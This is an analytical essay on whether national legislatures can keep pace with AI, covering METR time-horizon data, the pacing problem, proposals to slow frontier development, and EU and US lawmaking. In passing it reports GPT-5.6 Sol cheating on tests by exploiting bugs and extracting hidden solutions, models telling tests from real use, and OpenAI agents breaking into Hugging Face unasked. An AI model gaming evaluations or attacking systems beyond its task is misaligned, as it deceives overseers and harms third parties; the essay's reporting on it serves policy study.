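# Can national democracies govern transformative AI? Legislative speed and the case for city-states and polycentric governance

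## The question and the basic concepts

A company can now train an AI model, release it and replace it before a national legislature has passed a law about it. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, as Cotra noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). Its competitor OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and by late November the blogger thezvi was reviewing its successor in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law.

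Some writers conclude that national democracies cannot govern advanced AI, and that authority over it will or should pass to city-states, special zones, competing jurisdictions or many overlapping regulators. Critics reply that national governments have faster tools than ordinary legislation and that slow procedures protect people. They also doubt that a small jurisdiction could control frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

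The AI at issue is usually transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution. Because the definition is based on effects, a collection of ordinary systems that took over most office work and research would meet it, but a highly capable system that nobody used would not. People disagree about whether such AI will arrive, and those who expect it differ by decades over the date. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically if AI systems begin to speed up AI research.

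That range matters to the dispute about legislatures. If transformative AI is thirty years away, a parliament that needs four years to pass a statute has time to replace a failed one with a better one. With only three years, it may not finish its first attempt before the technology arrives.

### What a national government can do, and how long it takes

Comparisons of AI with lawmaking tend to set the release dates of models against the dates of statutes, the laws that legislatures pass. National governments also have three other instruments: agency rules, executive orders (with emergency powers) and voluntary guidance. How long each takes varies a good deal between countries and subjects, so the figures that follow are rough.

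A statute begins as a bill. A committee studies it, hears witnesses and amends it, and then the full chamber debates and votes. Where there are two chambers, the second repeats the work and both must agree on one text. A president or monarch then signs it, though in some countries a president can refuse. A contested bill on a new subject commonly takes one to four years, and many bills never become law. In the US Congress, bills expire if they are still pending when the two-year term ends. Legislators may also set a statute's start date a year or more ahead to give companies time to prepare. Legislatures can pass a bill in days when a large majority agrees that there is an emergency, so the usual duration reflects disagreement as well as procedure.

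Delegated authority is the power to make binding rules, granted to an agency or official by statute. In the United States, the agency publishes a proposed rule and takes written comments from the public, typically for one or two months. It then responds to the significant comments and publishes a final rule, which normally takes effect at least 30 days later. The agency has to build a record that will survive a lawsuit, and the whole process often takes one to three years, sometimes longer. British ministers can make regulations under an existing act in weeks or months, and Parliament can reject these but can almost never amend them. In both countries, the agency or minister has this power only if the legislature has granted it, and a court can strike down a rule that goes beyond the grant.

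A president or prime minister can sometimes act alone, by executive order or decree. Officials draft the order over a few days to several months, government lawyers check it, and the leader signs it. It often takes effect the same day. An American executive order directs the executive branch and must rest on power the president already has under the constitution or a statute, so it mostly affects private companies indirectly, for example through the terms of government contracts. Declaring a national emergency gives the president additional powers that Congress wrote into statutes in advance, such as the power to block certain foreign transactions. Courts can suspend executive orders and emergency measures, and the next president can cancel them on the first day in office.

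Voluntary guidance needs no legal power. An agency consults companies and researchers and publishes a standard, or ministers and executives sign a joint list of commitments. This takes between a few weeks and about two years, and a company that ignores the standard or the commitments breaks no law. Guidance can still gain legal weight later, because a large customer can write it into a contract and a court may treat it as evidence of what a careful company does.

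So the measures a government can take quickly are usually less binding or less durable. If a leader can take a measure this week, companies can often ignore it or a successor can cancel it. Delegated rules come closest to being fast, binding and durable, provided that the legislature has already passed the enabling statute.

### Jurisdictions, zones and city-states

A jurisdiction is a territory or body with its own power to make and enforce rules. France and California are both jurisdictions. A special zone is an area inside a country where the government replaces some national rules with different ones. A charter city is a special zone built as a new city. A city-state is a city that is also a sovereign country, with its own courts, borders and foreign policy. Singapore is the standard example. Dubai is often discussed alongside it, but Dubai belongs to a federation, the United Arab Emirates,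 and shares power with the federal government.

Polycentric governance means rule by several decision-making centres that are formally independent but take account of one another under shared rules. The political economists Vincent and Elinor Ostrom developed the idea.

City-states, special zones and polycentric systems contrast with "national democracy" in different ways. A city-state has a small national government, which may or may not be democratic. A special zone depends on a national government, which can usually take back what it granted. A polycentric system can include national regulators alongside states, cities, courts and private standard-setters. Someone who argues for "decentralising" AI governance may therefore mean a smaller sovereign, a local exemption from national law, or more regulators over the same company, and evidence for one of these is not automatically evidence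 for another.

### Three claims that people run together

The case against national democracies contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

One claim is that national democracies are slow. We can check this against the record by counting the months between a proposal and a binding rule for each of the four instruments.

Another claim is that legislatures are too slow for this technology. Judging it requires knowing how quickly the technology changes and which of its features a rule depends on, as well as the dates of bills. A rule that names a particular test score may be out of date before it takes effect, while a duty to report serious accidents may serve for ten generations of models. The harm from acting late also has to be weighed against the harm from acting too soon. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers: early action can entrench measures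 that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence can leave society exposed to serious harm. A legislature that waits a year for better evidence is therefore slow, but not obviously too slow.

The last claim is that smaller or more dispersed governance would do better. Supporting it requires evidence about these alternatives as well as about the failures of national legislatures. A city-state might pass an AI law in a week and still have no power over a developer in California. Someone who accepts that legislatures are too slow could also conclude that they should delegate more power to national agencies, that developers should slow down, or that no government of any size will keep up. The claim could also be true even if legislatures were fast enough, since a small jurisdiction might write better AI rules than a large one that had plenty of time.

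### The pace of AI in late 2026

Even documents that need no votes have trouble keeping up with AI. In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) explained that they were publishing an interim update to the first *International AI Safety Report* nine months after it appeared because a single annual report could no longer capture the pace of change.

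The best-known attempt to put a number on that pace comes from METR, a nonprofit organisation in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. Its time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt a set of self-contained tasks, and for most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful completion times as the task's length. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the results. If t is the time a task takes a person and h is the model's horizon, one can write the fitted chance of success as

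1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where β measures how sharply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, the task length at which the curve gives a success rate of four in five, and this is always shorter.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a human expert, not how long the model works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The odds of success also vary among tasks of similar length. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor, who will need longer than a colleague who knows the code.

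Even with those limits, the growth has been fast. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The last two figures in that series came within fourteen months of o1's release, and the horizon grew eighteenfold over that period. A parliamentary committee that opened hearings on the day o1 came out would quite possibly not have brought a bill to a vote by then.

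Published doubling times have shortened from about seven months to about three. The seven-month figure covers models from 2019 to 2025. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in a release called Time Horizon 1.1 and estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Those estimates predate METR's March correction of a statistical mistake in its measurements. The newest figure, about 3.6 months, comes second-hand from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which cites a report in The Information on an update that METR published on 20 November 2026. By the same account, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

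Small differences in doubling time become large when compounded. Over the three years that a bill might take to become law, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by about 35, a doubling time of 3.6 months by about 1,000, and one of three months by about 4,000. The larger figures are poor forecasts, since nobody knows whether the recent rate will hold for three years, but the argument clearly depends heavily on the assumed rate. Experts have trouble forecasting even over short periods. In January 2026, Cotra, who works at METR, gave a median forecast of a 24-hour horizon by the end of the year. In early March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

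METR itself has warned against relying on the latest values. To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and the newest models fail few of them. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from about 5 hours to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it then had. Only five of its 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions, and its estimated horizon ranged from 11.3 to more than 270 hours depending on how METR counted the cheating. METR considered none of these values reliable.

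The November update was partly a response to this problem. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, but capabilities are still "getting harder to measure", according to the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The models did worse on work that calls for judgment. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which cites MIT Technology Review's coverage. Even so, METR rated newer models "borderline above the bar" on this work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

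Critics think the measure overstates what the models can do. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are unrealistic because they are scored automatically and involve no other people, and that the human times come from a small and biased sample. Figures from inside the companies partly support this objection. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his own adjustment to the data, sixteen at OpenAI. By his calculation, estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. He also finds that the real-world horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations imply.

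But progress that is slower than on the benchmark can still be fast compared with lawmaking. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents raised their success rate on research tasks of two to four hours from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. In most countries, a bill that entered committee in March would still have been there in October. Humans remained central to the research, and success rates varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing some of the code that runs finished models.

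It is less certain whether the pace is increasing. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. In November METR published a study of Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that the use of AI in the research accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. METR called both estimates very uncertain. Legislators and other outsiders cannot easily check them, because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration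 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

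## The argument that law is too slow for AI

The figures on AI's pace become an argument about government once someone sets them beside the time a legislature takes to pass a law. Written out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The capabilities of AI systems change substantially within months.
2. Legislatures take years to pass a law.
3. Good rules for a technology must change as fast as the technology does.
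4. Nobody can govern the pace of the technology itself.
5. Therefore national legislatures cannot govern AI.

The conclusion does not follow unless we also assume that a legislature governs only by rewriting its own statutes and never delegates. The premises also do not depend on a country's size. If they are true, they count against a city-state's parliament too, unless it can legislate in months.

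### Where the argument comes from

The oldest part of the argument is a dilemma that the British academic David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and it has little to do with slow parliaments. While a technology is new, a government could easily change its course but does not know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is plain, industries, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it has become difficult. One of his examples was the car. A British royal commission of the early 1900s thought the worst thing about cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

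Even a parliament that could pass laws overnight would face this dilemma, because it would lack knowledge early on. Collingridge still thought control was possible, and he advised decision-makers to prefer choices they could easily reverse if they turned out to be wrong.

The argument that law is too slow for AI starts from the pacing problem, the claim that law changes more slowly than the technology it governs. The legal scholar Gary Marchant and his co-editors devoted a book to it, *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011). Marchant argued that the problem arises because legislators tend to write laws as if a technology will not change, and because legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to adjust. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, describe the pacing problem as the "structural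 inability" of legal institutions to keep up with technological change. Defining it this way presupposes that legal institutions cannot keep up, so it is more useful to treat the pacing problem as a claim that may hold for some laws and not for others.

In *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004), the American political theorist William Scheuerman argued that when law falls behind social change, power moves from legislatures to presidents and ministers. Under the traditional separation of powers, legislatures deliberate slowly and make general rules for the future, courts judge what has already happened, and executives deal with the present. As economic and social life speeds up, general rules become outdated sooner and more situations seem to call for an immediate response, which favors the executive. Scheuerman regarded this as a danger to liberal democracy, but his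 book does not argue for abandoning the nation-state. Because the shift he described takes place within national government, his account gives more reason to expect AI policy by executive decree than by city-states.

Writers on AI have mostly applied these ideas to a technology that changes faster. The "evidence dilemma" of Bengio and colleagues is close to Collingridge's, but they add that models have become harder to test before release, because they now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Lawmakers may therefore wait longer for the evidence they need as the systems improve. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues also thought it too early to assess in detail how new legal requirements in the EU, South Korea and California would affect developers' practices or the risks.

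MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make the most dramatic version of the argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade by greatly increasing the amount of research. Forethought, the research organisation that published the paper, estimates that AI's "cognitive labour" is growing more than twentyfold a year. If AI systems did as much research as all human scientists in one year and twenty times as much the next, while human research stayed the same, total research effort would rise from 2 units to 21. Progress would rise by less, because discoveries get harder to make and many experiments need laboratories and time.

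*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* finds that if AI can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, very rapid development would follow, even if computing power stopped growing, gains in algorithmic efficiency slowed, and AI systems did not improve themselves in a feedback loop.

If technology moved ten times as fast as it does now, a bill that took 39 months would be pending for about 32 years' worth of developments at today's pace. That is like introducing a bill on the internet in 1994 and passing it in 2026. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe a problem of volume. They expect new weapons of mass destruction, AI-enabled autocracies, races to claim resources in space, and digital beings that may deserve moral consideration. These would force consequential and hard-to-reverse decisions "in rapid succession". A legislature that could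 handle any one of them in time might not be able to handle ten. MacAskill and Moorhouse want preparation to begin before the acceleration does.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI can go from an amusing toy to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" in the several years Congress can take to act. He grants that legislatures are often slow for good reasons, because governments have grave powers. His account of Anthropic's own lobbying illustrates Collingridge's dilemma. In 2023 and 2024 the company expected serious risks but could not tell what form they would take, so it feared that detailed rules would miss the real dangers. It supported laws requiring developers to disclose their safety procedures and report incidents. By 2026 Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules, but he worried that the first government actions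 were already at least a year behind.

### Months against years

Both empirical premises hold on the usual measures. One can combine them in a single formula. If a capability doubles every d months and a legislature takes L months to act, then the capability grows in the meantime by a factor of

2^(L/d).

The EU's AI Act took about 39 months from proposal to entry into force. If L = 39 months, task length grows about 48-fold while the bill is pending at METR's older doubling time of seven months, and about 860-fold at a doubling time of four months.

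Only the ratio L/d matters, so halving the time a law takes has the same effect as halving the speed of the technology. With a four-month doubling time, either change reduces the growth factor from 860 to about 29. To keep growth within a factor of two, a legislature would have to finish within one doubling time, or four months. Hardly any parliament passes a contested bill that quickly. A small, efficient parliament that took a year would still see an eightfold increase, so the formula gives small jurisdictions less of an advantage than one might expect.

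But these factors describe task length, which does not measure risk. A model that can do 860 hours of bookkeeping is not 860 times as dangerous as one that can do an hour of it. A model that gives one correct piece of advice about a pathogen may be dangerous even if it cannot do any other task that takes longer than five minutes. Risk also depends on who has access to a system, what safeguards its developer has added, and how well potential victims can defend themselves.

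Suppose risk grows as task length to the power k, so that risk multiplies by 2^(kL/d). If k is 1, the 860-fold increase in task length raises risk 860-fold too. If k is one third, risk grows by a factor of about 9.5, and if k is zero, it does not grow. There is no accepted estimate of k, and it surely differs between risks such as cyberattacks and biased hiring software. Risk may not grow smoothly either. It could stay low for years and then jump when systems gain a particular ability.

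The formula also doesn't measure how obsolete a rule has become. A law against using a cloned voice to defraud someone still applies when voice cloning improves.

A more basic objection to comparing the pace of legislation with the pace of AI capabilities comes from *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that the speed that matters to society is how quickly people and organisations change what they do with AI. In their account, AI methods advance, companies build products with them, people adopt the products, and work may then be reorganised, with each stage taking longer than the last. They compare AI with electricity. Factory owners began by replacing steam engines with electric motors, but the large gains in productivity came decades later, after they had redesigned buildings and production lines around electric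 power. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the term does not mean unimportant.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, hospitals will take years or decades to adopt AI, and a legislature can keep up. Regulation is one reason adoption is slow. Amodei, who expects AI to transform medicine, notes that a drug candidate typically spends seven to eight years in the American or European regulatory pipeline. Faster laboratory discovery does not shorten that period much unless regulators change their procedures.

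Adoption figures give some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week and that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did, although adoption probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that counting users exaggerates the change. Many people who have tried a chatbot use it for only a small part of their working time, and a company can buy a subscription for every employee without reorganising anything.

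I find the slow diffusion argument persuasive for harms that require wide use, such as job losses or unfair decisions about benefits, but much less so for harms that a single system can cause. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked them to attack it, and the attack did not require any customer to adopt the agents first. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. This is one executive's forecast, but most bills spend longer than that in a legislature.

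Narayanan and Kapoor have since qualified their view. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written with forecasters who expect a much faster transition, they agreed that a strong form of artificial general intelligence would not be a normal technology if companies developed and deployed it in the near future, though they still doubted that this would happen soon. Both groups also agreed that governments should build the capacity to follow what happens inside AI companies.

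### Which rules go out of date

Some rules must change as fast as the technology, but others clearly need not. Thresholds for training compute are the best example of a rule that ages quickly. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 operations to train counts as posing a "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise, and its developer has extra duties. Training compute is a practical measure because a developer can calculate it, and can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test. When the legislators chose the threshold, models with more training compute were also generally more capable.

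Developers then found another way to improve their models, which Bengio and colleagues call "inference-time scaling". They give a reasoning model more computing power for its intermediate steps, which has brought particularly large gains in mathematics, software engineering and science. A model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations, for example, falls just under the European threshold. If its developer allows it a hundred times as much computing for each question, it may solve problems that it previously could not, but its training compute stays the same. The training needed to make good use of the extra steps counts towards the total, but the computing later used to answer questions does not.

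More efficient training also weakens the threshold, because a developer can reach the same capability with fewer operations. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, warn that rules on computing power might quickly become obsolete for this reason. A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. As computing gets cheaper, more developers cross it with models far behind the frontier, and the regulator has to spend its time on them.

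A statute can stay current even if its compute threshold becomes outdated. The AI Act allows the European Commission to change the threshold and to designate a model below it as a systemic risk. The testing law that Amodei proposes for the United States also has a compute threshold, but only to select the models that a third party must test. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. If the threshold became outdated, testers would examine the wrong models, which would be a real failure. But the safety standard would not depend on the threshold, so officials could correct the selection without writing a new standard.

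Companies have had the same difficulty with their own safety policies. In the comparison by Bengio and colleagues, xAI bases its thresholds on scores from public benchmarks for dangerous capabilities, while OpenAI's "Critical" level covers capabilities that could introduce unprecedented new pathways to severe harm. Once most models score near the top of a benchmark, xAI needs a new test. OpenAI's wording could last for many generations of models, but someone has to decide whether a particular model meets the description, and at present OpenAI's own employees make that decision.

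Legal duties go out of date even more slowly. Under the ordinary law of negligence, a company must take reasonable care and pay for the harm it causes if it does not. Legislatures do not have to amend this duty when a better precaution becomes available. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court considered two tugboats that had lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had missed the weather warnings because they had no working radios. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, and no statute required them, but the court held that careful owners would have done so, and a duty much older than radio now in effect required tugs to carry one.

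This adaptability has drawbacks. A company may not learn what reasonable care required until a court rules, possibly years after the accident, and a victim may be unable to prove which system caused the harm. Liability also deters a company only up to the amount it could pay. If an AI-assisted attack did more damage than the developer was worth, the excess would add little deterrence. Amodei wants regulation as well as liability, and he does not want compliance with AI legislation to protect a company from lawsuits. The blogger thezvi agrees on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and writes that liability "cannot do the job on its own".

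Delay can also work against a company, when the company needs permission before it can sell a product. New drugs, for example, stay off the market while the regulator decides. Under this kind of rule, a slow regulator may keep good products from people who need them, but it does not lose control of the technology. The pacing argument is about systems in which companies may act until a law stops them. That has been the normal situation for AI, though a legislature could change it.

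### Whether anyone can govern the pace

AI's pace depends partly on people's decisions, such as when to begin training a model and whether to use it to build its successor. *We Must Pace the Frontier* treats that pace as something companies and governments can choose. Amodei argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can catch up. He thinks even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, and mentions that society would also gain time for public deliberation. He says he did not support a slowdown in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones available then, so they would have had little use for the extra time.

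Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer would give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Unless outsiders can see what a company is training, they cannot know whether it has slowed down.

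A more specific proposal followed at the end of November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI systems that improve their successors, and powers to pace the frontier. The speed limit is the most novel part. According to NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026), a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training an advanced model before using it to improve the next generation's capabilities, with narrow exceptions for safety and alignment tests.

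We can estimate the effect of this waiting period with the lag formula if we assume, generously, that each doubling of task length requires a new generation of models and that the wait adds its full length to each doubling. A 90-day wait would then lengthen a four-month doubling time to seven months and cut growth over 39 months from 860-fold to 48-fold. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has begun on a trial basis would cut it only to about 430-fold. Both effects would probably be smaller in practice, because researchers can keep working with older models during the wait. Still, a modest delay repeated in every generation could help a legislature keep up as much as a large reform of its procedures would.

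Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. This shows that a company can change its own schedule, but not that a government could force an unwilling company to do so or that competitors will follow. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* points out that Anthropic and its competitors kept announcing more powerful models after the September essay. Amodei's motives are also open to question, since his company was preparing to go public when he wrote the essay.

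The political obstacles are larger. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he agreed with the aim. But according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected a slowdown, and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the idea an attempt to curb China's AI development. Amodei writes that some forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and will need government support. He is presumably referring to competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals to hold back a product. According to Punto Informatico, a law may have better prospects in the new Congress, which has a Democratic majority, but the president could veto it.

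Having governments slow AI to give legislatures time is somewhat circular, because a binding slowdown probably requires legislation, which itself takes time. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's proposal that companies agree on voluntary standards while the laws are on their way. Such standards are weakest against the company that most wants to break them. The circularity is limited, though, because a law that slows the technology has to pass only once and gives every later law more time, so it is a sensible law to pass first. If it took 39 months to pass, however, most of the growth that worries Amodei would already have happened.

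Some critics think Amodei asks for too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control. Amodei calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the most powerful systems first. thezvi, who is more worried about the risks than Amodei, doubts that the milder measures would have much force. He thinks a company could satisfy a requirement for risk reports without changing its behaviour, and says the developers have not given embedded evaluators everything that "employee-like access" promised.

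The premise that nobody can govern the pace of AI therefore seems too strong, though it may well turn out that nobody does in the next two or three years.

### From slow law to ungovernable AI

Many experts expect governments to fall behind AI and still want them to regulate it. Ojanen and colleagues ran a Policy Delphi, a multi-round survey designed to bring out disagreements over policy as well as agreement. They questioned 29 European specialists in mid-2024, 22 of whom answered the first round. In that round, 81% thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast over the next ten years for governments to keep up, leaving gaps in regulation, and 86% considered this undesirable.

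The figure measures expectations among a small group, mostly academics, policymakers and people from think tanks or NGOs, with only two from industry. The question was about gaps, which every field of law has, so expecting them is a weaker claim than saying that governments cannot govern AI. One respondent observed that the AI Act had taken years to draft and that many people still thought it rushed and premature.

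Another rejected the idea that law is in a race. On this view, regulation states a society's values and expectations, and new technologies must conform to them. A ban on racial discrimination in lending does not become outdated when a bank replaces its loan officers with a neural network. The bank has to make sure the network complies. I think this is right about many of the most important rules, but it does not fully answer the pacing argument. A society can be clear that nobody should help terrorists make a pathogen and still not know which tests a model should pass before release. Someone has to write those tests and revise them often.

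In the second round, panelists rated what would keep the AI Act effective as the technology changed. Enough resources for enforcement authorities came first, with 84% calling this important or very important. Updating the rules through delegated and implementing acts, which the Commission can adopt without a new statute, came second at 78%. A definition of AI that does not depend on a particular technology reached 61%, and regulatory sandboxes came last. Only 18 people answered, so the exact order deserves little weight, and a panel with more members from industry might have ranked sandboxes higher. Still, the preference for enforcement is striking because the group largely expected governments to fall behind.

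The respondents' own example was European data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation had applied for more than four years when OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, so the legislature had acted well before the product existed. Several respondents complained that the authorities had done too little to enforce the regulation.

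## How fast national democracies have acted on AI

A law starts to matter when officials can penalise someone for breaking it. That may be years after the law passes, which is where comparisons between the speed of AI and of legislatures usually end. The reasons for delay also differ considerably between the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom.

### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Its draft banned a few uses of AI, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set requirements for "high-risk" ones, such as software that ranks job applicants. It had no specific rules for general-purpose models, which can serve almost any purpose. The Council, which represents the member governments, had begun to discuss such models when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, nineteen months into the procedure. The Council adopted its position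 six days later and left most of the detail on these models to the Commission. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for their developers to its version of the act. France, Germany and Italy argued that autumn for codes of conduct instead. In December 2023, after more than 36 hours of talks, negotiators agreed on a separate chapter for general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that pose a systemic risk.

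The EU agreed on the text of the AI Act about a year after the surprise of ChatGPT. If it had finished the act in eighteen months, the law would have had no chapter on the models that now cause the most concern, and the EU would have needed to amend it almost immediately.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its bans applied only from February 2025 and its duties on general-purpose models only from August 2025. The Commission could not enforce those duties until 2 August 2026, when it gained powers to demand documents, evaluate models and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers with models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to make them comply.

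The high-risk duties were also due to begin in August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and several member states had not yet chosen the authorities that would enforce the rules. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, the change entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline. Most high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and those built into products such as medical devices have until 2 August 2028.

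About 79 months will pass between the proposal and the first high-risk duties. The act took 39 months to enter into force, and the other 40 are the wait before those duties apply. Legislators working twice as fast would have shortened the total by only a quarter. Faster standards bodies and better-prepared national authorities might have saved more.

The Omnibus is also evidence that the EU can revise its own rules. *The closing window for AI governance*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, warned that the Act would be difficult to amend. The EU then amended it in about eight months. Postponing a duty is easier than creating one, because the companies concerned rarely object. But the same package also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child sexual abuse. That ban took effect on 2 December 2026, less than a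 year after users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, had posted large numbers of sexualised pictures of real women on X.

### Congress and the White House

The United States has no comprehensive federal statute on AI, although Congress started discussing one early. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, formed a bipartisan working group in 2023. A year later the group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. No general law on safeguards followed. In November 2026, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, said, "There's a perception that we haven't done anything."

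Congress has acted on narrower questions. The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Senators introduced it in June 2024, but it expired when that Congress ended. They reintroduced it in January 2025, the House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and the president signed it that May, eleven months after the first attempt. Platforms then had a year to set up a procedure for removing such images. Hardly anyone in Congress opposed the bill, which is not true of any serious plan to regulate frontier developers.

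The United States had a binding rule on the largest AI models before the EU did, and kept it for about a year. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute, to make developers report on the training and safety testing of these models. The reporting duty took effect within about three months. President Trump cancelled the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

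Trump has since preferred what he calls "self-policing". On 29 September 2026 he signed an accord with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. The Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as voluntary and focused on steps such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. It leaves room for later regulation. Because the accord is voluntary, it is evidence of how quickly the White House can obtain commitments from companies rather than how quickly the country can make binding rules.

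Congress did less that autumn. At the end of September, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) identified only one AI measure that might plausibly pass before the November elections, a "relatively toothless" one on consumers' electricity costs. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, records that a bill of that kind cleared an early Senate vote on 9 November, by 73 to 25. By then Democrats had won both chambers, and Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) describes plans for many new bills on AI systems and data centres.

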